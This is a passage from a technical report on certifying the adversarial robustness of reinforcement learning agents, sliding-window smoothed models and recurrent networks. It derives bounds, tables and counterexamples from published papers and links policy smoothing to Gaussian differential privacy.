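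*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) describes an agent that allows for the true state being anywhere within the attacker's limit of the observed one. For each action, the method passes this region through the network layer by layer to get a guaranteed lower bound on the action's value, and the agent picks the action with the highest bound. Suppose that walking straight ahead is worth 0.9 if a pedestrian is at the observed position but could be worth as little as −0.1 at another possible position, while turning aside is worth 0.7 at the observed position and never less than 0.6. This agent turns aside, whereas an ordinary agent, which compares only the values at the observed position, goes straight. The method allows a different limit for each sensor, since an error of 0.1 in a position in metres is not comparable to an error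 of 0.1 in an angle.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that moves at one metre per second and chooses among eleven headings while another agent crosses its path. When the robot used the ordinary network, noise or an attack on the other agent's observed position caused many more collisions. The number of collisions fell as the researchers widened the region of possible positions that the robot guarded against.

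The guarantee bounds only a value that the network computes. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has made these values equal to the true optimal ones, and Kumar and colleagues object that without this assumption the method guarantees only that the network's estimate is stable. Even perfect values would not account for later attacks, because an optimal Q-value assumes correct play from the next step onwards. If the attacker can make the agent choose an action worth 0.01 less than the best one at every step, the losses add up to 1 over 100 equally weighted steps. A follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes the result as a certificate of solution quality that holds although nobody knows the true state. Given what a Q-value measures, the certificate covers the quality of a single decision, not of the whole sequence.

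A certificate for the action itself does not depend on the network's values being accurate. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) computes an upper bound on how far the value of any other action could rise above that of the chosen one. If the bound is at or below zero for every alternative, no permitted change to the observation can alter the action, so the reward and the next state stay the same too. If the first action is certified, the attacked run reaches the same second state as the unattacked one, and if the second action is also certified, it reaches the same third state. If every action through the end of the run is certified, so is the total reward.

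Ordinary training gave no certified actions in the four Atari games tested. Agents were then trained with a penalty on any state where the bound allowed the action to change. The table shows the results when the attacker can change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. The last column gives the lower of the rewards under two attacks.

| Game | Actions certified | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
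|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

In Pong and Freeway, the certificates covered the total reward of every tested episode. In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions had no certificate, but neither attack reduced the reward. These results don't show whether the agent was robust and the bounds were too loose to confirm it, or the agent was fragile and the attacks were too weak to reveal it.

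The agents in this experiment saw one frame at a time, so memory played no part. Many agents for the same games choose each action from several recent frames. A certificate for those agents that covers changes to only the newest frame would have the same defect as the certificate for the moving average.

### Why one uncertified step matters

Suppose the actions at 99 steps of a 100-step episode are certified, but the action at step 40 is not. An attacker may be able to change that action, and the game then continues from a different state. The certificates for steps 41 to 100 apply to states on the unattacked run, which the attacked run may never visit. The only guaranteed reward is the reward from the first 39 steps plus the minimum the rest of the game could yield, which may total zero if the game gives its only reward at the end.

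One could try to simulate every possible continuation. Zhang and colleagues consider n uncertified states with m possible actions at each, which gives mⁿ runs. (Their paper prints nᵐ, which swaps the base and the exponent.) In an episode of 1,000 steps, BankHeist's certification rate of 98.4% would leave 16 steps uncertified. With two possible actions at each of those steps, there are 65,536 runs, and with six there are nearly three trillion. The number could be higher, since each new run passes through new states that may also lack certificates.

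We can therefore infer little about the share of wholly certified episodes from a high share of certified steps. The table shows what the share of certified steps implies for the share of wholly certified episodes when every episode has 100 steps.

| Steps certified | Episodes certified if failures are spread as widely as possible | If failures are independent | If failures fall in as few episodes as possible |
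|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |
| 95% | 0% | 0.6% | 95% |

If 99% of steps are certified, a 100-step episode has one uncertified step on average. The share of episodes certified at every step can then range from 0%, if each episode has exactly one uncertified step, to 99%, if one episode in a hundred is uncertified at every step and the others are fully certified. The 37% figure is 0.99^100, which assumes that certification failures at different steps are independent.

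Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and it is hard to predict whether the dependence helps or hurts. Successive frames resemble each other, so failures come in runs, which helps by concentrating them in fewer episodes. But if the difficult moment is when the ball reaches the paddle, it occurs in every rally and therefore in every episode. The only reliable method is to record, for each complete episode, whether every step had a certificate.

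Zhang and colleagues stress that even if every test episode is fully certified, the result covers only the starting conditions they tried, because nobody can run every possible start. If the test episodes start in the same way as real ones and involve the same randomness, the share that is fully certified estimates how often a new episode will be immune to attack.

### Actions that change a little

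A robot's motors take continuous commands, and almost any change to the observation alters the command slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound how much the command can change at each step, rather than certify that it stays the same. Turning this into a bound on the reward would require knowing how a slightly different command changes the robot's next state, and how that difference grows over the following steps. They consider this too hard except in the simplest environments, such as balancing a single pole.

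They do prove one bound on the total reward that tolerates changed actions. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let D be the largest such distance between the agent's action probabilities with and without an attack, over all states and all permitted changes. Let R be the size of the largest reward in a single step, and let a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as one now. Then the attacker can lower the expected total reward by at most

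2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D.

With γ = 0.99, the usual choice, the factor multiplying R × D is about 19,800. The total reward lies between −100R and 100R, so it can never fall by more than 200R, and the bound adds information only when D is below about 0.01. For an agent that always takes its top action, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useful only if no permitted change alters any action in any state. The proof also assumes that the attacker's change depends only on the current state. This does not weaken the attacker if the agent has no memory, because the past affects what follows only through the current state, but the theorem does not cover agents with memory.

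A small D does not show that an agent is good. In a three-state example from the same paper, the attacker can make any state look like any other. The best ordinary policy collects a reward of 100 without an attack and 0 under attack. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random has D = 0 and collects 50 in both cases.

Later work treats the two goals separately. *CROP* (2021) defines one certificate for the action in a given state and another for the total reward when the attacker changes every observation in the episode. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds a version of the total reward that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. Training agents to avoid risk generally improved this bound, but too much caution made it worse.

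### What survives correlated data and an adaptive attacker

The repaired certificate for the moving average guarantees that the alarm stays off if each of the ten readings changes by less than 0.1, because their mean then also changes by less than 0.1. Like the smoothing radius, the certificate does not depend on whether the readings are correlated.

The proof also holds against an adaptive attacker. Whatever she observes, she ends up making ten changes, and the proof covers every set of ten changes within the limit. Her observations may help her find the most damaging set, as may correlation that makes the next readings easier to predict, but the bound already covers that set.

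The same holds for any worst-case bound that covers every item the prediction uses. Kumar and colleagues, for example, bound the drop in a sliding-window model's expected performance at one step by adding up a term for each item in the window. Each term depends on the size of the change to that item and on the noise, but not on the data distribution. With smoothing, the attacker must still choose her changes without knowing the noise.

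Feedback limits what such a bound means, even where it remains valid. If a Pong agent made a wrong move before step 50, a certificate at step 50 compares the agent's action on the altered picture with its action on the true picture of the current game. It does not compare the attacked game with the one the agent would have played without the attacker.

The chance of a wrong certificate also grows with the length of the episode. If each step's smoothing certificate uses fresh samples and has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in 100 steps is at most 10%, however the steps depend on one another. Over 1,000 steps, this bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. To keep the overall risk over those 1,000 steps at one in a thousand, each step needs a risk of one in a million. If all 1,000 noisy copies at a step lead to the same action,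 this stricter requirement lowers the certified radius only from about 2.46σ to 2.21σ.

Correlation does affect guarantees that are themselves averages over inputs, such as certified accuracy.

| Guarantee | Condition it needs | Effect of correlated natural inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same output when only the current item changes | The attacker has not altered any earlier item or stored value that the model uses | None |
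| Same output when any item in use changes | The certified region covers every item that contributed to the prediction | None |
| Smoothing certificate for one prediction | The region covers every item in use, and the attacker does not know the noise when she chooses her changes | None |
| Smoothing certificate for several steps together, with the standard Gaussian proof | The attacker's changes do not depend on the noise at any step | None |
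| Lower bound on the value of an action | The network's values are accurate, and the attack ends after the current step | None |
| Same total reward, derived from certified actions | Every step of the episode has a certificate that covers all the observations the agent uses | None for a given episode, but the share of certified episodes can change greatly |
| Certified accuracy | New inputs come from the same source as the test set, and the attacker does not choose them | The usual error bar is too narrow |
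| A limit on the average rate of wrong approvals, set with calibration inputs | The order of the calibration inputs and the new clean input carries no information | The limit can fail |

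## Certifying predictions made from a window of recent inputs

If a model uses only the last w items, a change to one item can affect at most w predictions. Kumar and colleagues use this limit to derive a certificate for a stream of any length. Their system adds random noise to each item and runs the model once per prediction, whereas standard smoothing runs it thousands of times per prediction and takes the most common answer.

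The certificate covers average performance. At each step, a score between 0 and 1 records how well the model did, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let Z be the expected score, averaged over the stream, without an attack. Let Z′ be the lowest value it can take when the attacker's changes average at most ε per item. Then

Z − Z′ ≤ wψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and changes measured in ℓ2 distance, ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where erf is the error function. The length of the stream does not appear in the bound.

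### Deriving the bound

Take a window of three items, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which the attacker replaces with x₁′, x₂′ and x₃′. Write F(x₁, x₂, x₃) for the expected score once the system has added its noise. The proof goes from the clean window to the attacked one in three swaps:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) → F(x₁, x₂, x₃′) → F(x₁, x₂′, x₃′) → F(x₁′, x₂′, x₃′).

The total change in F is at most the sum of the changes from the three swaps.

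Each swap changes the distribution of one noisy item. Averaging the score over the noise on the other two items leaves a function of that one item, with values between 0 and 1. The averages of such a function under two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance, and they differ by exactly that much when the function equals 1 wherever the first distribution has the higher density and 0 elsewhere. Two normal distributions with centres a distance d apart have equal density halfway between them, so their total variation distance is Φ(d/(2σ)) − Φ(−d/(2σ)), which is ψ(d). This is 0.04 for a change of 0.1σ, 0.38 for σ, and 0.68 for 2σ.

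The expected score at one step therefore falls by at most the sum of ψ(dⱼ) over the items in the window, where dⱼ is the size of the change to item j. Each item is in at most w windows, so its term appears at most w times when these limits are summed over the whole stream. The average drop is then at most w times the average of ψ(dⱼ).

The last step uses the concavity of ψ, meaning that it rises less and less steeply. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is never more than its value at the average. For example, if half the items change by 2σ and the rest don't change, the average change is σ and the average of ψ is 0.34, which is below ψ(σ) = 0.38. Since the changes average at most ε, the average of the ψ(dⱼ) is at most ψ(ε), which completes the proof.

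If the attacker can alter an item again in each window, the same steps work when each window's copy of an item is treated separately. Each copy appears in only one window, but there are w times as many copies as items, so the bound is again wψ(ε), where ε is the average change per copy.

### How the bound depends on the window

The table shows the loss that an average change of 0.1σ per item can cause. The middle column gives the published bound, and the last column gives the loss from an attack that concentrates the same budget on every w-th item.

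| Window w | Bound wψ(0.1σ) | Loss when every w-th item changes by w × 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 26 | above 1 | 0.81 |
| 50 | above 1 | 0.99 |

A model that is right 90% of the time on noisy, unattacked items is still right at least 82% of the time with w = 2, and at least 50% with w = 10. From w = 26, the bound is above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

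The attack in the last column shows why a proof can't avoid most of the factor w. Suppose w = 10 and every tenth item contains all the information the model needs. The model answers correctly if the noisy value of this item is below a threshold 0.5σ above its clean value. Without an attack, this happens with probability 0.69. The attacker raises each of these items by σ and leaves the others alone, so the average change per item is 0.1σ. Every full window contains exactly one changed item, and the probability of a correct answer falls to 0.31.

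Kumar and colleagues say they have not proved their bound tight. For changes fixed in advance, a short calculation in this report shows whether it is tight for two kinds of noise. The first is uniform noise over an interval of width b in each coordinate, for which Kumar and colleagues show that ψ(d) = d/b when d is the sum of the absolute changes. The attack on every w-th item then lowers performance by wε/b, which equals the published bound, as long as wε is at most b.

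Gaussian noise allows a tighter bound. Changes of sizes d₁ to d_w shift the whole window by √(d₁² + … + d_w²), which is at most their sum, so the expected score at that step falls by at most ψ(d₁ + … + d_w). Counting each item w times and applying Jensen's inequality as before then gives an average drop of at most ψ(wε). These are the values in the last column, so no attack fixed in advance can do more damage than the one shown there. The improvement is very small for short windows. For w = 26, it replaces an empty certificate with a maximum loss of 0.81, which is probably of little use.

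Long windows weaken the certificate in large part because the budget limits only the average change per item. If the attacker can instead change each item by at most 0.1σ, a window of ten shifts by at most 0.32σ in total, and the expected score at each step falls by at most 0.13, compared with 0.38 under the average budget. For the smart speaker's 50 slices, the score falls by at most 0.28. These limits also hold for an adaptive attacker, because the proof for policy smoothing gives the same Gaussian formula. A per-item budget is therefore the better choice when an engineer can justify it.

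The theorem also ignores the model's accuracy without an attack. For w = 1, Kumar and colleagues compare their bound with that of Cohen and colleagues, which starts from the probability p of a correct answer on the clean input. They find only a small gap for changes up to 2σ. The gap is larger for a very accurate model. If p = 0.99 for every item, changing each item by σ lowers the probability of a correct answer by at most 0.08, whereas ψ(σ) = 0.38. But an attacker with an average budget of σ can change some items more than others. Changing 30% of the items by 3.3σ may lower the probability by 0.82 on each of them and by 0.25 on average across all items. More than half of the gap between 0.08 and 0.38 therefore comes from letting the attacker divide the budget unevenly, rather than from a loose proof.

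An average guarantee doesn't protect any particular decision. With an average budget of 0.1σ, the attacker can leave 49 items unchanged and change one by 5σ, which can lower the expected score of a decision by up to 0.99. If one command to the smart speaker matters more than all the others, the speaker's owner needs a certificate for that decision. The standard smoothing bound provides one if the system treats the whole window as a single input, but the model must then run many times per decision. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) applies smoothing to time series in this way. Combining several networks trained from different random seeds makes the predictions vary less, which raises the lower limit on p, and the paper proposes a more efficient kind of ensemble.

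### When outputs reveal earlier noise

The published proof treats the changed items as fixed. An adaptive attacker may choose x₃′ after seeing an output that depended on the noise added to x₁ and x₂. Her choice then depends on that noise, so the proof cannot average over the noise on each item separately. The smart speaker leaks information about the noise in this way if it reuses each noisy slice.

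The bound wψ(ε) still holds for an attacker who changes each item once, under three conditions given below. The argument, which is derived here and does not appear in the paper, compares a clean run and an attacked run on the same stream. Each run's expected score does not depend on how its noise relates to the other run's noise, so we can link the two (a "coupling") in whatever way is most convenient.

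1. Before item j receives its noise, the attacker uses everything she has seen in the attacked run to choose a change of size dⱼ. The clean item xⱼ and the changed item xⱼ′ are now both fixed.
2. Draw the noisy versions of xⱼ and xⱼ′ together so that they are equal as often as possible. For any two distributions, the best pairing produces different values with a probability equal to the total variation distance, which here is ψ(dⱼ).
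3. The clean run's noisy item still has a normal distribution around xⱼ, whatever happened earlier in either run. The clean run therefore behaves exactly like a system that nobody is attacking. In the same way, the attacked run behaves exactly like the real attacked system.
4. The scores at step i can differ only if at least one noisy item in the window differs between the runs. The probability of this is at most the sum, over the items in the window, of the average value of ψ(dⱼ).
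5. Each item counts in at most w windows. Jensen's inequality limits the average of ψ(dⱼ) within each run to ψ(ε), and averaging over all runs gives wψ(ε).

The first condition is that the noise on an item is independent of everything the attacker knew when she chose her change. The second is that the attacker stays within her budget on every run, although by Jensen's inequality staying within it on average over the noise is enough. The third is that the stream does not react to the model's outputs. If a person replies to the smart speaker's chime, a single differing item can make all later sounds differ between the runs, even after that item has left the window. Certificates for systems that influence their inputs generally weaken as the episode gets longer.

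The condition on fresh noise is easy to violate when the attacker can alter an item again in each window. Suppose a system with w = 2 displays each noisy reading when it arrives, then classifies that reading one step later, reusing the same noise. All true readings are 0, and an answer is correct if the noisy reading is negative, so without an attack the system is right half the time. The attacker sees the noisy value on the display, and if it lies between −1.18σ and 0, she raises the second copy of the item just enough to make the noisy reading positive. She leaves the first copy alone, so her changes average 0.1σ per copy. The system is now right only 12% of the time, a drop of 0.38, although the theorem's bound on the drop is 0.08. If the system drew new noise for every window, the display would not help her and the bound would hold.

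### The speech and activity experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested the certificate on two tasks with w = 2. For speech, they joined recordings of the spoken digits zero to nine into longer clips, separated by background noise such as a running tap. For activity recognition, they used readings from motion sensors that people wore while they walked, climbed or descended stairs, sat, stood or lay down. In both tasks a convolutional network classified each window, and the correct answer was the class that filled most of the window. The last row of the table follows from the theorem.

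| | Speech | Activity recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Ten digits and background noise | Six activities |
| One item | 4,000 sound samples, or 0.25 seconds | 250 readings on six channels, or 5 seconds |
| Noise level σ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 4, 6, 8 and 10 |
| Average change at which the bound reaches 1 | 0.13 to 1.08, depending on σ | 5.4 to 13.5, depending on σ |

The researchers scaled the sensor readings to a standard deviation of 1, so the highest noise level was ten times the natural variation of a single reading. A network can recognise an activity through that much noise only by combining many readings, and each window contains 3,000. At that noise level, the bound reaches 1 for a change equivalent to 0.35 on every reading. For speech at the highest noise level, the corresponding change is only 0.017 per sample, on a scale from 0 to 1.

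Kumar and colleagues ran a greedy attack in two settings, one where the attacker could change each item once and one where the attacker could change it again in every window. In both settings, the smoothed models' accuracy under attack stayed above the certified level. This must happen if the theorem is correct, so the result mainly confirms that the code matches the proof. On the activity data, the second kind of attack brought accuracy noticeably closer to the certified level. Smaller windows gave stronger certificates, as the factor w implies.

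The theorem limits the expected score, and the average in a single run will differ slightly from that expectation. When the changes are fixed in advance and w = 2, scores two or more steps apart depend on separate noise, so the average over 10,000 decisions has a standard deviation of less than 0.9 percentage points. The difference therefore hardly matters on a long stream.

### Recurrent networks over a fixed number of steps

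The layer-by-layer verifiers used for single inputs can certify an individual decision without adding noise. Many models for sequences are recurrent networks, which read items in order and store what they have read in a hidden state, a list of numbers h. In the simplest design, item xₜ updates the state by

hₜ = tanh(A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ + b),

where the matrices A and B and the vector b are the same at every step. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the network starts each window from the same state h₀, then reading w items is the same computation as passing through an ordinary network with w layers, where a new item enters at each layer. Researchers call this unrolling the network.

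The verifier treats the network's starting state h₀ as a constant. A network that runs continuously enters each window in a state that depends on all earlier items, which the attacker may have altered, so the certificate does not apply to it. Resetting the network to h₀ before every window solves this problem, but the network then has to read each item w times.

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) describe the bounds in *POPQORN* as the first guaranteed bounds for recurrent networks. Their method works forward through the steps to find the range of values that can enter each tanh, and encloses the tanh over that range between two straight lines. It then works backward from the output. For an upper limit on a class's score, it replaces each tanh with the upper line if the neuron contributes positively to the score and with the lower line if it contributes negatively. After w steps, the limit is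 a linear function of the items alone. Moving an item by up to ε raises this function by at most ε times the size of the item's coefficients, and the increases from the w items add up. A search then finds the largest ε at which the predicted class's lower limit is still above every other class's upper limit.

The result is a certificate for a per-item budget. It covers every combination of changes in the window, so it also holds against an adaptive attacker.

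Ko and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, cutting each image into 4, 7 or 14 frames that the network read in order. The table gives average results for an LSTM with 32 hidden units, in ℓ2 distance. The third column shows the size of the changes an attack needed, and the last column converts the certified change per frame into a change to the whole image.

| Frames | Certified change per frame | Change per frame found by an attack | Ratio | Certified change to the whole image |
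|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.232 | 1.33 | 5.7 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.140 | 1.07 | 7.7 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 0.059 | 0.91 | 15 | 0.22 |

The true limit lies between the certified change and the one the attack found. Going from 4 to 14 frames reduced the certified change per frame by 74% but the change the attack found by only 32%. This suggests that the longer networks were somewhat easier to attack and that the bounds became much looser. On a server with 16 graphics processors, computing the bounds for 1,000 images took about four hours for 4 frames and a day for 14. At that speed, engineers could certify a sample of recorded windows but not each decision as the system makes it.

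The method can also vary one frame while holding the others fixed, which shows where a sequence is most sensitive. When the network read a digit as a series of pen movements, it usually tolerated larger changes to later movements than to earlier ones. Ko and colleagues say this is because a movement affects only the positions of the points after it.

### Why the bounds loosen and how to tighten them

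The bounds are loose because the verifier replaces curves with straight lines. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) gives the example of a ReLU neuron whose input lies between −0.04 and 0.09 at the first of two steps. The function has a corner at zero, and the two parallel lines that enclose it are 0.028 apart. The neuron can produce only one value for each input, but the verifier has to allow for every value between the lines.

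This error then passes through the recurrent connections. If a neuron feeds back into itself with a weight of 1.5 and stays active, an error of 0.028 grows to 0.21 over the next five steps. With a weight of 0.5, it shrinks to less than 0.001. Networks whose memory fades quickly are therefore easier to certify over long windows.

Lin and Hong reduce the error with a form of branch and bound that splits the neuron's range at zero. A ReLU is exactly a straight line in each half, so the gap disappears. In their illustration, before the split, the predicted class has a lower limit of 0.18 and another class has an upper limit of 0.21, so the certificate fails. After the split, the limits are 0.23 and 0.19 in one half and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The certificate holds in both halves, which together cover every possible input. For tanh, splitting narrows the gap but does not close it.

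Because ten splits may produce 1,024 cases, Lin and Hong estimate how much each neuron contributes to the predicted class's score and split only the most influential ones. They start with the earliest steps, because an improvement there tightens all later bounds. On image and pen-stroke data, splitting certified more inputs than using bounds without it, but took more computing time on longer sequences.

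An LSTM is harder to enclose than the simple design because it multiplies pairs of internal values, for instance to decide how much of its memory to keep. Each product is a curved surface over two variables, and the verifier has to enclose it between two planes. Prover, a tool from 2021, chooses each plane to be as close as possible to sample points on the surface, then shifts it if it cuts through the surface elsewhere. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepPrism, a tool that minimizes the volume between the two planes and also penalizes steep ones. DeepPrism certified more inputs than earlier tools in image, speech and sentiment tasks. The paper attributes part of the improvement to choosing both planes together. However, the quantity DeepPrism minimizes is a sum of one term for each plane, and no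 constraint connects the planes, so choosing them separately would give the same result. The penalty on steepness and an option to divide the region into smaller pieces are more likely explanations.

Other tools track how uncertain values relate to each other. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains that Cert-RNN represents the possible inputs with a zonotope instead of a box for this reason. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If two neurons equal the same unknown, the verifier can compute that their difference is always zero. With a box, which gives each neuron a separate range, it would have to allow a difference of up to 2.

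### Training a network that a verifier can certify

*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can be robust to any change in a single frame and still fail when several frames change together. It describes earlier certificates for recurrent networks as limited to one frame. That is true of POPQORN's experiments on text and pen movements, but its experiment on digit images allowed every frame to change.

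One verifier combines a zonotope with a box and keeps only the values that lie in both. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units that classified film reviews as positive or negative, it certified 14.8% of the reviews, compared with 6.8% for a zonotope alone, in the same computing time. For a GRU, which is similar to an LSTM but simpler, the share rose only from 17.4% to 17.8%.

Training made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues computed the worst score that the verifier could not rule out and trained the network to improve that score. The table compares this method with other training methods for the LSTM on film reviews. The attacker can change every number that represents a word by up to 0.03, and the last column gives the time for one pass through the training data.

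| Training method | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Certified | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 44.7% | 0.4% | 9 seconds |
| Adversarial training | 76.0% | 62.1% | 0.7% | 2.5 minutes |
| Cert-RNN, one frame at a time | 74.6% | 36.2% | 0.7% | 4 hours |
| RNN-Guard, all frames | 73.9% | 67.6% | 65.3% | 58 minutes |

The adversarially trained network could be robust on between 0.7% and 62.1% of the reviews. For RNN-Guard, the range is only 65.3% to 67.6%. Training against the verifier's bounds therefore made the network somewhat more resistant to attack, but mainly made that resistance possible to prove. It reduced accuracy only slightly on these reviews, but a single training pass through a larger collection of reviews took almost 13 hours, compared with a little over two minutes for ordinary training.

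These text certificates apply to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. A real attacker replaces whole words, and the certificate covers a replacement only if the new word's numbers lie within the certified distance of the original's. An engineer would need to check which substitutions meet this condition before calling the system robust to changes of wording.

All of these verifiers also assume that the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) drops this assumption and uses hybrid zonotopes, which extend zonotopes, to work out which states a recurrent network and its surroundings can reach together.

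## Certifying a whole episode when the system's actions change later inputs

When a system's outputs influence its inputs, altering one input can change every later one. The sliding-window bound does not cover this case, and a single uncertified action can make a chain of per-step certificates useless. Policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues developed for agents, avoids both problems by certifying the outcome of the whole episode. At each step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation, runs its network once on the result, and acts on the output.

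Choose any outcome of an episode, such as a total reward of at least 10, and let p be its probability without an attacker. If the Euclidean norm of all the attacker's changes over the episode is at most B, the probability of this outcome under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the smoothing formula for a single input, with B in place of ε. At each step, the attacker may decide how much of her budget to use based on everything she has seen so far. The single-input proof fails when the attacker can adapt in this way, but the bound is no weaker. Longer episodes weaken the bound because B has to cover every step. The table shows the bound for p = 0.9 when the attacker changes each observation by 0.1σ.

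| Steps | Total budget B | Probability under attack is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.5σ | 0.78 |
| 100 | σ | 0.61 |
| 164 | 1.28σ | 0.50 |
| 400 | 2σ | 0.24 |

The theorem assumes nothing about the system's environment, so it also applies to the smart speaker and the person who talks to it. Suppose that, without an attacker, the speaker gets through a minute of conversation with no false order 99% of the time. A minute contains 3,000 slices, and an attacker who changes each by 0.1σ makes a total change of 5.5σ. The guaranteed probability of no false order is then below 0.1%. If the attacker's total change is limited to σ for the whole minute, the guaranteed probability is 91%.

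### Why watching the system does not help the attacker

The proof first shows that it is enough to consider attackers who follow a fixed rule rather than choosing at random, though the rule may depend on everything observed so far. If an attacker tosses a coin at some step, at least one of the two results makes the outcome no more likely than it is on average over both. An attacker who always makes the change that goes with that result does at least as much damage.

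Now take the full record of an episode, and let ηᵢ be the sum of the attacker's change εᵢ and the noise at step i. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the worst-case outcome by comparing how likely each record is with and without the attacker. The agent and its surroundings respond to ηᵢ in the same way whether noise or the attacker produced it, so their probabilities cancel. The logarithm of the remaining ratio is

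[2(η₁·ε₁ + … + η_t·ε_t) − (‖ε₁‖² + … + ‖ε_t‖²)] / (2σ²).

The worst-case outcome consists of all records for which this ratio is below some cut-off. The boundary of this set need not be flat. Kumar and colleagues simplify the set by working backwards from the end of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 3 and the attacker makes changes of size 2, 2 and 1, which use it up exactly because 2² + 2² + 1² = 3². (If she had budget left over, she could enlarge her last change without reducing the worst-case damage.) Once everything up to the choice of the second change is fixed, the cut-off is a flat boundary for the noise at steps 2 and 3, and the attack shifts the centre of that noise by √(2² + 1²) = √5 at right angles to the boundary. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so a single change of √5 at step 2, with none at step 3, gives the same probability on each side of the boundary. Applying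 the same argument to steps 1 and 2 gives a single change of √(2² + 5) = 3 at step 1.

The attacker may react differently to different histories, but after using 2 of her 3 units she always has √(3² − 2²) = √5 left. For any number of steps, the argument therefore reduces the problem to one change of size B in the first coordinate of the first observation. She has seen no noise before making that change, so the calculation for a fixed shift applies, which gives the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma.

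The attacker can alter each observation only once, but the agent may reuse the noisy version later, because the outcome can be any function of the whole record.

### The same fact in differential privacy

Researchers in differential privacy reached the same result while studying how to protect the records in a database. In their setting, a curator adds noise to each answer about the database so that the answers reveal little about any one person's record. The curator's method, called a mechanism, is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling apart its answers with and without any one record is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ.

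Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, study an analyst who chooses each question and its privacy parameter μᵢ after seeing the previous answers. They prove that the whole exchange satisfies μ₀-Gaussian differential privacy if the curator stops before μ₁² + μ₂² + … exceeds μ₀². The same rule applies when the analyst fixes the parameters in advance.

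| Policy smoothing | Gaussian differential privacy |
|---|---|
| Episode without or with the attacker | Database without or with the record |
| Offset ηᵢ at one step | Noisy answer to one question |
| Change of size d | Question with cost d/σ |
| Total budget B | Total privacy budget B/σ |

We can derive the policy smoothing bound from this theorem by imagining an analyst who simulates the agent, its surroundings and the attacker. At each step she asks a question whose answer is noise alone in one case and noise plus the attacker's change in the other. She can compute the total reward from the answers, so the theorem limits how much the reward's distribution can differ between the two cases. The two results therefore establish the same inequality. Smith and Thakurta's version is more general because each step may use any noise that hides the change at least as well as the corresponding Gaussian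 noise.

Their proof is also shorter. It simulates all the answers from a single normal draw W₀, without knowing whether there is an attack. Suppose the analyst chooses questions for which the attack shifts the mean answer by 0.6 and then 0.8, so that the squared shifts sum to a total budget of 1. W₀ has variance 1, and its mean is 0 without the attack and 1 with it. Let U be independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.64. The simulated answers are 0.6W₀ + U and 0.8W₀ − 0.75U. Both have variance 1, they are uncorrelated, and their means are 0.6 and 0.8 times the mean of W₀, like the real answers. The formula for each answer uses only the shifts chosen so far, so the analyst can see one answer before she picks the next shift. Anyone who could detect the attack from the answers could therefore detect it equally well from W₀ alone.

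Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022) independently proved the result at about the same time in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*. They used a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current one.

### Other kinds of noise

With other kinds of noise, an attacker can benefit from watching the system. Suppose a system reads one switch, then reads a second switch and a dial together. Both switches are off, and noise reverses each switch reading a quarter of the time. The dial's noise is uniform over a fixed range. The attacker can turn on the first switch. At the next step, she can either turn on the second switch or turn the dial by a fifth of the noise's range, but not both. The system fails if both switches read "on", or if the first reads "off" and the dial shows a value that noise alone could never produce.

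Without an attack, the system fails 1/16 of the time (6.25%). If the attacker must fix her plan in advance, she does best by turning on both switches, which raises the failure rate to 9/16 (56.25%). No other system with the same clean failure rate does worse against a fixed plan. But if she can see the first reading, she turns on the second switch when that reading is "on" and turns the dial when it is "off". The failure rate is then 9/16 + 1/4 × 1/5 = 61.25%, so a certificate derived for fixed attacks would be wrong.

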